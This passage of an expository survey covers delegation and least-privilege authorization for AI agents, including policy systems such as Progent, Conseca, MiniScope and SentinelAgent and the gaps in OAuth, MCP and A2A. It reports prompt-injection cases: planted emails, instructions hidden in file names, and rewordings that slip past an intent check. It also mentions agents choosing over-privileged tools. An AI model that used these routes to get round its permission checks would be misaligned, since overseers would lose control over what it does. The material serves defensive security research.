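For immediate withdrawal, Asor points to an online delegation server that Sweeney proposes in another draft, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*. Agents would obtain and use their tokens through this server, which would hold the current delegation tree and could refuse a revoked agent and all its descendants at once. Asor describes the two drafts as halves of one design. The hashes and constraints in a token let an offline verifier reconstruct the records such a server would hold.

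No method of withdrawing a permission can stop or undo an action that has already started. Zhou and Zhang explain that revocation blocks future reads but can't recall a summary that Reader has already delivered. If B's $200 payment is still unresolved at 12:01, revocation prevents a retry, but the original payment may still go through, and only the payment service could cancel it.

### When an agent has two employers

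A tree of delegations is too simple if agents share specialists. Say Ben's agent, Reviewer, has also delegated work to Reader. If the company withdraws Ana's delegation to Planner and revokes everything below it, Reader loses access in the middle of Ben's job.

*VERA* (2026) treats the delegations as a graph G in which each delegation is an edge. If someone withdraws edge e, the agents that should lose their authority are

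reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where reach(G) is the set of agents that some path connects to an original source of authority, and the backslash means "without". To compute this, software lists the agents that have a path, removes the edge and lists them again. The agents missing from the second list lose their authority. For Ana's withdrawal, those are Planner and Researcher. Reader stays because Ben's path still leads to it.

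In replays of signed delegation records, *VERA* correctly identified which agents should lose access in all 500 cases. It also preserved access in all 320 cases where revoking the whole subtree would have cut off an agent with a second valid path. These results cover only the choice of agents, and a file store with an old copy of the graph would still revoke access too late.

The formula returns a set of agents, not a set of permissions, so software would have to apply it to each permission separately for Reader to keep access to Ben's files and lose access to Ana's. The formula also assumes that any one path is enough. If a purchase needs approval from two of three finance managers and one of the two who approved it withdraws, a path from the other still exists, but the purchase no longer has enough approvals.

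### What still works without a connection

An expiry time or a file limit can be checked using only the token and the request. Enforcing a shared budget requires more information, and Zhu and Wang prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose two offices share a budget with $100 left, and each must approve any purchase that fits the last balance it received. If the connection between them fails after both have received that balance, each could approve a $100 purchase, and together they would overspend the budget.

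1. If only the first office receives a $100 request, it must approve.
2. If only the second office receives one, it must approve as well.
3. If both receive one, each has exactly the same information as when it was alone, so both approve, and the agents spend $200.

Random choices don't help, because if each office might approve a request on its own, they might also approve at the same time. The only solution is to decide before the outage which office may spend the $100. For Ana, the company could assign each of the three Researchers $50 to spend offline and keep the other $350 in the shared counter. The Researchers couldn't use the $350 during an outage, but nobody could spend it twice.

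Much the same reasoning applies to forbidden pairs of actions. Suppose one server controls access to finance files and another controls outside mail. If they lose contact, they may allow both actions, which are harmful only in combination. The company has to choose in advance which action to keep allowing during an outage. It could let agents open files and hold all outside mail until the servers reconnect.

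Signed labels make that choice less severe, because the mail server can read the restriction from the message without contacting the file server. It still has to trust the software that attached the label, and every agent and tool in between has to preserve it. An outside firm's agent could paraphrase the figures and send them on without the label, so the company would have to treat unlabelled text from that firm as restricted.

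## Who writes the rules, and do they match what the user meant?

Budgets, labels and token chains enforce limits that somebody has already written. Ana wrote hers as a table, but most people would only ask Planner to "prepare the Q3 report". That request gives a goal but no folder, payee or expiry time, and it leaves open whether Planner may buy data or show the draft to anyone.

Surapani and colleagues list five limits that together give an agent only the authority it needs, and Ana's request doesn't set any of them. Somebody has to limit which tools the agent can see, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, restrict the tool's arguments, and limit how much of the output returns to the model and what a sub-agent receives.

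Even a precise request can be hard to turn into a permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user telling an agent to transfer a quarter of a Citi balance to Chase. No fixed scope can contain the right amount, because it depends on a balance the agent hasn't looked up yet. The paper therefore proposes using the task itself as the authorization, so that a service accepts only the operations the task implies. This suits a bank transfer, but few operations follow with certainty from a request like "prepare the Q3 report".

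An administrator, Ana or a language model could supply the missing limits. The administrator knows the company's rules but has to set the limits before anyone knows the job, so they will be too strict for some jobs and too loose for others. Ana knows the purpose of the job but has little time for questions. A model can write rules for every job in seconds, but it can misread the request.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

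Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combine all three. In slightly simplified notation, a policy for Researcher might be:

```
allow read_file when { path == "/finance/q3/summary.pdf" }
allow pay       when { payee == "DataCo" and amount <= 200 }
```

A policy can also contain "forbid" rules, which the enforcement point applies first. The enforcement point blocks any call that matches no rule, then stops the run, asks the user, or returns an explanation to the agent.

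A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need a change, without seeing what the call returned. If so, a model drafts a new policy with the returned text in view. An SMT solver then tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows. This is the subsumption check again, applied to one agent's policy over time. If the test succeeds, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, even if the new policy only swaps one permitted payee for another.

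Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

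In these runs, however, software approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the low rates reflect how well the model wrote policies. When a person reviewed every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never approve an unrestricted payment or a malicious recipient. They also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because attacks that stay within the task's permissions are outside Progent's stated scope. Another such attack would be a vendor using its web page to persuade Researcher to buy the more expensive of two datasets.

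The results don't include how many unneeded rights the agents held. There were probably many, because a fixed general policy allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. If a rule in the general policy matches a call, that rule decides whether the call is allowed, so the model can't narrow what the administrator has allowed. If no rule matches, the model's policy decides. *Progent* claims that the combined policy never allows more than the general policy alone, but the procedure guarantees this only for calls that the general policy explicitly forbids. If an administrator allowed reading and didn't mention payments, the model could still allow payments. MAPL avoids both problems by intersecting policies.

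*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that text planted in a tool's output could cause an update that loosens them. The solver detects when an update loosens a policy, but this helps only if someone then rejects the update.

In a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, Progent also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But all seven agents shared one policy, which would have given Reader the same payment rights as Planner. The test therefore provides no evidence about narrowing permissions from one agent to the next.

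### Conseca: rules from trusted context

Progent's later policies depend partly on text that an attacker may have written. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, avoid this with Conseca, in which a model writes the policy once per task. The model receives only the request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer has marked as trusted. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, a regular expression for each argument, and a plain-English reason that a person can audit. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

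One of their examples shows how a rule can fail to match its stated reason. Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The model's stated reason is that the recipient must be on the work email list, but its expression only checks for "@work.com" in the address. That also accepts colleagues who aren't on the list, and even an outside address that ends in "@work.com.example.net". The rule also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down".

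Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 file and email tasks five times under each of four policies.

| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 |
| Fixed policy that allows everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed policy that blocks every change | 0.0 |

The agent failed some tasks because Conseca refused steps that the task didn't strictly require but the agent relied on, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used only one planted message, so it can't establish how often attacks would succeed.

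Tsai and Bagdasarian name two fundamental limits. The model may misunderstand the user's preferences or what the task requires, and it can't predict actions that depend on data it isn't allowed to see. The second limit affects Ana because Researcher learns which files matter only by reading them. The prototype trusts file names. This would help the model write a narrower policy, but an outsider who can name a file in /finance/q3 could put an instruction in the name.

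*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) extends this approach to sub-agents with CapScope, a system for coding agents. CapScope sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any agent has read the project's files, and sub-agents can derive authority only from that ceiling. Because the delegating agent still proposes each sub-agent's share, planted text could distort how Planner divides its authority, but it couldn't increase the total.

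### MiniScope: permissions fitted to a plan

With MiniScope, a model plans the job but doesn't choose the permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, have the agent submit its planned tool calls. MiniScope groups those calls by the OAuth scopes that allow them and treats a scope that allows more calls as broader. It then finds the cheapest sufficient set with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. In simplified form, let xₛ be 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₛ be the cost assigned to that scope:

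minimise Σ wₛxₛ, such that the chosen scopes allow every call in the plan.

If Planner only plans to list and read files, the program picks a read-only scope instead of full access. Ana must approve any scope she hasn't already granted, and Planner never holds her credentials.

Zhu and colleagues generated synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and tested whether language models could find the smallest set of permissions for each request. Commercial models found it 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. The team's solver also identified six real connectors that had more permissions than they needed.

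The permissions the solver chooses are minimal only for the submitted plan and the available scopes. If planted text has already changed the plan, MiniScope calculates exactly the permissions the attacker needs, and only Ana can stop the attack, by refusing to grant them. A read-only scope may also cover every file she can open. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't prevent extra calls within a granted scope, so Planner could still read payroll. They leave systems with several agents to future work.

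There may also be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its optimum is unique. Suppose one scope allows reading files and sending mail, and another allows reading and deleting files. Either is enough for a plan that only reads files, and neither contains the other. The costs in the formula then determine whether Ana risks a leak or a deletion, a choice she would probably want to make herself.

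### Scopes matched to the task

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) moves the judgement about which scopes a task needs into the authorization server. The server compares the scopes an agent requests with the meaning of its task, and issues a token for only those the task needs. Planner therefore can't get a scope just by asking for it.

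However, a matching error ends up in a validly signed token. For Ana's report, finance.view looks like a good match but might cover far more than one folder. A payment scope looks unrelated to the report, so the server might refuse it, even though Ana was willing to pay for market data. The server also depends on an accurate description of the task, which a misled Planner might not give.

Models often choose more authority than they need, even without an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have been enough. Training may reduce this. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a case study in which a trained model delegated a land-boundary question to an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. It gave each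 one narrower access to tools and folders than the untrained model did, and the job still succeeded.

These systems are hard to rank because their developers measured different things. Shi and colleagues counted attacks and completed tasks, Tsai and Bagdasarian mainly counted completed tasks, and Zhu and colleagues counted excess permissions and approval requests. Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed criteria and recommend measuring false refusals and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

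### The Delegation Chain Calculus

None of these four systems carries the purpose of a job from one agent to the next. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, attempts this with a Delegation Chain Calculus, designed for US federal agencies. Each delegation is a token with nine parts:

τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, hₚ, tₑₓₚ, sig)

| Part | Meaning | In Researcher's token |
|---|---|---|
| id | identifier | a unique number |
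| src, dst | delegating and receiving agents | Planner, Researcher |
| σ | permitted actions | read files, make payments |
| ι | "intent vector", a list of numbers that a model computes from the task's wording, stored with that wording | computed from "collect market data for the Q3 report" |
| π | security rules that must keep applying | "log every payment" |
| hₚ | hash of the parent token | hash of Planner's token |
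| tₑₓₚ | expiry time | 14:00 |
| sig | signature of a central service | the service's signature |

The central service signs every token, so Planner can't delegate offline. The calculus requires seven properties of a chain.

| Property | Requirement | Method |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A child's permitted actions lie within its parent's | comparing sets |
| P2 | The subtask is consistent with the original goal | word lists and a language model |
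| P3 | Every security rule from the first token still applies | comparing sets |
| P4 | An auditor can trace each action back to a person | following the hashes |
| P5 | Damage stays limited after a violation | live checks for high-risk tools, periodic checks for medium-risk ones, later audits for the rest |
| P6 | The agent makes only listed calls | comparing each call with a list |
| P7 | The agent returns only listed types of output | comparing output labels with a list |

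All the properties except P2 are deterministic, provided the central service works as designed. A model checker found no violation of them in 2.7 million states. But they cover less than Ana needs. P6 lists the web addresses an agent may call, so it can permit payments but cannot express Researcher's $200 limit. P7 doesn't check the content of outputs whose type is permitted, so salary figures labelled "summary" would pass.

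Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks and 366 harmless.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| P2 alone, with an off-the-shelf model | 13.3% |
| P6 alone | 86.7% |
| P7 alone | 13.3% |
| P6 and P7 | 100% |
| P2, P6 and P7 | 100% |

None of these combinations blocked a harmless scenario. With 150 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 97.5% to 100%. Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built the attack categories so that P2, P6 or P7 could catch each one. Patil acknowledges that an outsider's benchmark would be stronger evidence.

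The intent check added nothing to the total, although it can stop an attack before the agent receives a token. Training the model on 190 examples raised its detection rate from 1.7% to 88.3% in cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from its training. *SentinelAgent* also lists 88.3% as a result on the 150 benchmark attacks, but that figure seems to come from the cross-validation, because no whole number of attacks out of 150 equals 88.3% (132 is 88.0% and 133 is 88.7%). When Patil reworded attacks to sound innocent, 20 of 23 got past P2.

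P2 also has a design weakness. If the model finds that a subtask contradicts the goal, the service overrides that finding when the subtask's description contains a harmless word such as "verify" and none of the listed malicious words. An attacker who knew this could ask Researcher to "verify the salaries with our new auditor".

### Can a list of numbers state a purpose?

An intent vector could have a syntax and a decision procedure, since software can compare two lists of numbers and always reach an answer. But it has no semantics, because nothing defines which actions a given vector allows.

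Patil argues that no deterministic check on ordinary language can avoid both missed attacks and false alarms, unless people write their requests in a formal grammar. Patil bases this on an analogy with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every program, but says the argument is not a formal proof. As evidence, Patil gives eight task descriptions that each have an innocent and a malicious reading. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean community support or selling the data to insurers. The off-the-shelf model classified all eight as neutral, and the trained model classified six as neutral. Patil therefore treats the intent check as probabilistic and relies on the other six properties for guarantees.

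P2's three steps work on the text of the tasks, not the vector. Comparing vectors by similarity would be a poor substitute for attenuation. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of "read one file" and "read every file" is narrower. Small changes also add up. If each of three hops turns the vector by 20 degrees in the same direction, neighbouring tasks have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but Reader's task and Ana's have only 0.50. A verifier that compared only neighbouring tasks would approve every hop. P2 avoids this by comparing each subtask with the original goal.

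### Asking Ana

If neither the administrator nor a model can be sure what Ana meant, the system can ask her. Zhu and colleagues found that existing products ask before every call, only before risky calls, once when the user connects a service, or not at all. MiniScope asks when a plan needs a new scope. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

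NIST warns that relying too heavily on approval requests causes "consent fatigue", and compares this to an attack that floods someone with login prompts until they approve one. MCP's elicitation feature, which lets agents ask a person for more input, creates another risk because an agent could use it to ask for a password. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to ask fewer questions, but Ana can't approve details that depend on files nobody has read yet.

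Progent needs Ana's approval less often, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. But she still has to judge each request, and a legitimate expansion can look just like a malicious one because both follow from text the agent has read. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from the authority to make it. For example, a company directory that supplies the auditor's address has no authority to approve sending the auditor more files. The solver could make Ana's decision easier by showing her a call that only the new policy would allow, such as a $180 payment to an unfamiliar vendor.

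*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends turning instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit. Ana could then approve a whole policy before work starts. She would still have to notice that an expression such as "@work.com" accepts outsiders, which most finance managers would miss.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a model reads Ana's request to "prepare the Q3 report" and writes a rule that allows payments of up to $200 to any vendor. The solver proves that every later policy is narrower, the signatures are valid, and the payment service confirms that a $150 purchase fits the rule. Each check is correct, but Ana never wanted to buy anything. The checks can't prove that the rule matches what she wanted, because the solver receives only the rules. A faster solver or a more expressive language would have the same limitation.

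A rule can miss the user's purpose and still limit the damage. Progent's first policy, which a model wrote from the user's request, reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% without later updates. Patil similarly argues that in SentinelAgent, an attacker who gets past the intent check can still make only the listed calls. This is a good reason to use formal rules even if a model drafts them, but it doesn't justify assuming that the user wanted everything the rules allow.

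The administrator at Ana's company could set firm bans for all jobs, such as a ban on payroll access. A model could then draft a policy from Ana's request before any agent reads outside text, and Ana could confirm the folder, the payees and the total, which matter most. If the model misread her request, Planner could still waste up to $500, but Ana would have seen that limit before the job began.

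## Why do current standards lack a formal delegation language?

Even if Ana approves the right limits, Planner has to pass them on in a form that the file store, the payment service and any outside vendor can interpret. SPKI certificates, XACML's delegation profile and NGAC are older standards that can express who may pass on which rights. But agents in 2026 mostly rely on OAuth, MCP and A2A, none of which defines a general language for limiting a delegation. Niyikiza knows of no OAuth standard that lets a service verify a whole chain offline and check that each hop narrowed the authority.

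### OAuth scopes, MCP and A2A

Each service decides what its OAuth scopes mean, but the core specification, RFC 6749 (2012), has one rule about narrowing them. When an application renews its access, it may request fewer of the scopes the user approved, but not new ones. If Planner has `finance.read` and `payments.make`, it can get a token with `finance.read` alone, but not one limited to summary.pdf unless the company has already defined a scope for that file. Because the rule applies only to an application renewing its own access, it doesn't help when Planner hands work to Researcher.

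According to Booth and colleagues, MCP's primary method for authorizing agents is OAuth, and its specification follows OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the standard. Since 2025, MCP has forbidden servers to pass an agent's token on to another service. A reporting tool that receives Reader's token therefore needs a separate one for the payroll database. But MCP doesn't define how the second token's limits should relate to the first's, so the tool may use its own broad rights and become a confused deputy.

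An agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and the login methods it accepts, which can include OAuth. Whoever runs the receiving agent decides what each caller may do. A2A has no standard field for a limit such as "at most $200, and only to DataCo". Planner can put the limit in the task message, but only as ordinary text that a model has to interpret.

### Prior actors in Token Exchange

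Token Exchange, RFC 8693, comes closer to recording Ana's chain. An agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it wants to act for, and can add an actor token that identifies the agent itself. It can also request particular scopes. After Planner has obtained a token to act for Ana, Researcher can exchange that token for its own, and Reader can then exchange Researcher's. In simplified form, Reader's token would contain:

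```
{ "sub": "Ana",
  "scope": "finance.read",
  "exp": "13:00",
  "act": { "sub": "Reader",
           "act": { "sub": "Researcher",
                    "act": { "sub": "Planner" } } } }
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper. Under RFC 8693, the file store bases its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and prior actors are informational only. Suppose the company discovers at 12:15 that an attacker controls Researcher. Reader's token names Researcher as a prior actor, but a file store that follows the standard must ignore that when it decides on Reader's request. `act` alone therefore cannot meet the first of the eleven requirements, a rule that can test every principal in the chain.

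The nested names don't include any limits either, so the token doesn't show that Ana allowed $500 and Planner only $200. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to issue a narrower token. Such a rule would be hard to write because the new token may be for a different service whose scopes have different names. The server applies whatever policy its owner has set.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further gaps. The authorization server alone writes the `act` field, so there is no independent proof that Researcher agreed to delegate to Reader. OAuth's existing delegation mechanisms also cannot pause an exchange while Ana decides whether to approve a new agent.

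Unlike Niyikiza's token chain, Token Exchange identifies Ana to the file store, through `sub`. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, says that for every action a service should separately check whether the agent may perform this kind of action and whether the person it acts for is entitled to this particular resource. A service that checks only the first can become part of a confused-deputy attack. If it handles the second by giving the agent all of the person's permissions, anyone who takes over the agent gets them too. With an exchanged token, the file store can make the first check on Reader and the second on Ana, but it still can't see the limits set in between.

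### Structured permissions without a comparison rule

Rich Authorization Requests, RFC 9396 (2023), let a token describe permissions as structured objects. Planner's payment permission might be:

```
{ "type": "company_payment",
  "payees": ["DataCo"],
  "max_amount": 500 }
```

Suppose Researcher's object has the same type and a lower maximum of 200, but no `payees` field. The missing field might mean that Researcher may pay nobody or that it may pay anyone, so the lower maximum doesn't show that the object is narrower. Only the designer of the `company_payment` type can decide which meaning applies. RFC 9396 acknowledges that there is no simple way to compare two arbitrary objects. It warns servers against comparing them field by field, because the fields can interact, and leaves the comparison to each type's definition.

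The format can still hold a delegation language. Niyikiza's tokens, for example, define one such type and add the comparison rules. OAuth lacks a type with comparison rules that many services have agreed to use.

Liu and colleagues leave this part open too. Their draft adds a signed record for each hop to the token issued in an exchange. To bring in Reader, Researcher sends the authorization server a proposal with Reader's identity, the scope and, optionally, a policy. The server can ask Ana to approve the proposal first, for example if Reader is new, the operation is risky or the delegation crosses into another organisation. The server then checks the request, signs the record and adds it to Reader's token. Researcher can also sign the record, so that neither it nor the server can invent or deny the delegation alone.

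Each policy must be at least as restrictive as the one before. However, Liu and colleagues expect the policy field to be absent typically, in which case only the scope applies. If the field is present, the policy language and the comparison method are "implementation-specific". A company can use Rego, XACML, ALFA, or anything else the delegator and the server agree on.

A rule in Rego shows how much this leaves to the implementer. Suppose Planner's policy allows a payment if

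`input.amount <= 500`

and Researcher's policy allows one if

`not input.amount > 200`

Researcher's rule allows a request with no amount, even though its limit looks stricter than Planner's. Without an amount, the comparison in Rego has no result, and `not` turns the missing result into true. Planner's rule refuses the same request. If the payment service treats a missing amount as "pay the whole invoice", Researcher has more authority than Planner, yet a server that compared only the two numbers would approve the delegation. If Researcher's policy were in XACML, the server would have to translate one of the two policies before it could compare them.

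### Context for other services

The remaining standards move information between services or between components. The OAuth group's identity chaining specification covers requests to another organisation. When Researcher wants data from an outside vendor, it exchanges its token at the company's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the vendor's server, which checks the grant and issues its own token. Both servers may add, change or remove fields, and Liu and colleagues note that the specification deliberately leaves the format of the result undefined. The company's `finance.read` could become the vendor's `docs.standard`, and Researcher could not tell from the names whether the new scope is wider.

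In August, NIST listed Rich Authorization Requests, Transaction Tokens and AuthZEN as three mechanisms that could help give agents finer permissions, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊* (2026), a Japanese report on NIST's post.

Transaction Tokens carry the details of a request along a chain of services. If Researcher's $180 payment goes from the payment service to a fraud checker and then to the accounts ledger, each service can see who asked for what and on whose behalf. The tokens don't give Researcher a way to derive a narrower credential for another agent, which is why Niyikiza describes the two designs as complementary.

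AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the messages between an enforcement point and a decision point. The file store (the enforcement point) sends a request to check whether a subject (Reader) may perform an action (read) on a resource (summary.pdf) in a context (12:30), and the policy engine (the decision point) returns a decision. The company can then replace one policy engine with another without rewriting the file store. But the two engines can apply entirely different rules and both conform to AuthZEN, because it leaves the policy to the engine. The company could put Ana's whole chain into the context, but another company's engine wouldn't be able to interpret it.

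### Why nobody filled the gap

Part of the reason is that OAuth was designed to let people give an application access to their account at a service without handing over their password. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, gives the example of an application that reads someone's calendar. The core specification therefore describes one application obtaining access from one authorization server. Reece observes that such frameworks generally assume a small, fixed number of hops and a service that can reach the authorization server. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, adds that they assume a person at a browser who gives consent. These assumptions are documented, but their role in keeping a delegation language out of the 2012 standard is a reasonable inference. They don't explain why Rich Authorization Requests, which appeared eleven years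 later and allow very detailed permissions, have no general comparison rule.

The best-documented explanation is that the standards deliberately leave policy to whoever runs the service. RFC 6749 lets each authorization server define its scopes, RFC 9396 lets each type define its comparisons, and the identity chaining specification leaves the translated fields open. Newer proposals often do the same. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls the task an agent receives a "mission" and treats translating a mission into a set of permissions as out of scope. This approach lets a bank and a calendar service use the same protocol and keep their existing rules without agreeing on what a permission is. It is an inference that the designers chose it for this benefit, because the specifications show the choice more clearly than the reason for it.

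Tools also lack a shared vocabulary. An MCP tool publishes its name and the form of its arguments, so Planner can learn that a payment tool takes a number called `amount`. But one vendor may count in dollars and another in cents. If Planner writes "at most 20,000", the limit is $200 at the vendor that counts in cents and $20,000 at the other. Carleton (2026) documents a similar problem in a draft about giving agents access to online services, where the meaning of identity fields and policies differs between providers. The claim that this prevented a delegation language is an inference, and XACML is evidence against it, because XACML standardised the form of rules without standardising what "read" means. A missing vocabulary limits what a delegation language can guarantee between organisations, but it doesn't prevent anyone from defining the language.

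In two documented cases, specifications dropped features because rules were hard to compare. The XACML committee removed its limits on intermediaries because the search for a valid chain became intractable, and Niyikiza cut the constraint types that were hardest to compare. For OAuth as a whole, this explanation is only an inference. RFC 9396 gives a different reason, that services attach different meanings to the fields, and a faster algorithm wouldn't change that.

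Competition among proposals is the weakest of the usual explanations for how the gap arose, because the gap is much older than the recent rush of proposals. Competition may well explain why the gap closes slowly. Kasselman and colleagues warn that many teams work in isolation and reinvent existing mechanisms, and Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on some part of agent identity or delegation. The proposals are split between two IETF groups, OAuth and WIMSE, which works on identity for software that runs across several systems. Liu and colleagues, Niyikiza and Hassan (2026, *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*) address OAuth, while Reece, Asor and Sweeney address WIMSE.

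Rivals do cooperate. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has authors from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, and one of them, Aaron Parecki, also co-wrote Liu's draft. Asor intends to converge with Niyikiza. Patents could complicate standardization. *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (Reece, 2026), filed in July 2026, names Reece as the patent holder or applicant. A working group may want to know the licensing terms before it builds on the draft, although the filing doesn't show that a future standard would infringe a patent.

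A further explanation, also partly inferred, is that the groups have had to deal with identity first. Carleton reports that in practice companies give all the agents in one installation a single shared credential. The file store can't enforce a rule that confines Reader to summary.pdf if it can't tell Reader from Planner. Kasselman and colleagues divide an agent identity system into layers, with identifiers and credentials at the bottom and authorization and policy further up, and each layer depends on the ones below. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agents need fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing. If the lower layers are unfinished, it makes sense that few people have worked on a language for the top ones.

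The evidence suggests that current standards lack a formal delegation language mainly because their designers deliberately left policy to each service, which caused few problems while chains were short. XACML's editors had the impression that nobody wanted their delegation profile, which fits this explanation, but nobody has measured the demand.

### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

NIST has treated delegation as an unsolved problem throughout the year. Booth and colleagues asked in their February concept paper how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. Of the standards they were considering, only NGAC defines a model for access policies. The others cover tokens, login, the identities of people and software, and connections to tools.

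The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). The responses helped shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Booth and three co-authors published on 27 October. Under these principles, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, people intervene when the risk is higher, and the agent can't alter the log of its actions. Its permissions are set separately from its decisions about what to attempt. NIST doesn't expect any single principle to stop a confused deputy, which takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions.

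Biometric Update also reports that NIST acknowledges today's standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations. These could show which combinations of existing standards work, but a guide built on commercial products can't by itself ensure that two companies mean the same thing by "read".

The OAuth group addressed the subject more directly. Sweeney reports that the IETF revised the group's charter in June 2026 to include agents acting on behalf of users. The group held online meetings in September, and scheduled more for October, on whether some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold. The 14 September meeting was about a new way for software to prove that it holds the key tied to its token. That would protect Planner's token against theft, but it wouldn't ensure that Researcher's token is narrower.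 Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

None of the five main drafts is a standard. An individual draft represents only its authors' views. If a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over the text but can still change or abandon it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone posts a new version, so an expired draft wasn't necessarily rejected.

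| Draft | What it offers | Latest known version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | signed records of each hop | 00, June 2026 | individual; active in July, due to expire on 8 December 2026 |
| Reece | requirements, with no mechanism | 02, August 2026 | individual; active on 1 December, due to expire on 4 March 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | a framework of existing standards | 03, July 2026 | adopted by the WIMSE group, whose own draft has replaced it |
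| Niyikiza | tokens with comparison rules | 01, June 2026 | individual; active in October, due to expire on 17 December 2026 |
| Asor | tokens with a smaller vocabulary | 01, September 2026 | individual; due to expire on 7 March 2027 |

The IETF lists the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as "Expired & archived", but only because the working group's version, AIMS, replaced it. AIMS is the only one of the five drafts backed by a working group, and it expressly proposes no new protocol. The two drafts that contain a method for comparing permissions are both still individual proposals.

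Reece's requirements suggest what an agreed solution might have to do. The first is that a service must be able to verify, from the credential alone, that no hop has more permission than the one before. This is hard to meet because a vendor that receives Researcher's permission can't compare it with the previous hop's unless the vendor and Ana's company agree on how to do so. Asor designed the tokens in *Agent Delegation Chain* to satisfy this requirement. But Reece also wants the requirements to work with the identity and messaging formats already in use, and those formats leave the comparison to each service.

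Under the tenth requirement, a person's approval at the moment of action must cover the exact action, including its arguments, and a service may rely on it only once. Suppose Ana approves "$180 to DataCo" and the payment call contains `amount: 18000`. Someone must have declared in advance that the tool counts in cents. If that mapping is missing or ambiguous, the vendor must treat the approval as invalid. Applying the same rule to delegated limits would prevent the mistake that turns $200 into $20,000.

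### One language or a small common core?

The case for one common language depends on delegation chains that cross organisations. A vendor with hundreds of customers could implement one set of comparison rules instead of one for each customer. Researchers could verify those rules once, and an auditor could read any company's chain. A common language would also remove conflicts like the one between the Niyikiza and Asor drafts, which give the same hop-limit field different meanings.

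The objections to a formal delegation language are practical. A language that covers payments, files, medical records and machinery would need many kinds of condition, which would make its rules hard to compare. Companies would also have to translate their existing rules, which can introduce mistakes like the one with Rego's `not`. XACML is a discouraging precedent because its delegation profile is little used.

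The alternative is a small core that every service implements, with extensions for special needs. The core could contain expiry times, hop limits, exact values, numeric limits and lists of allowed values. Niyikiza's June version follows this plan, with core types and registered extensions. Hassan's draft also uses a few elements. Each link in its chain narrows the scope, keeps or tightens a set of conditions, and keeps or shortens the expiry time. The verifier checks every link.

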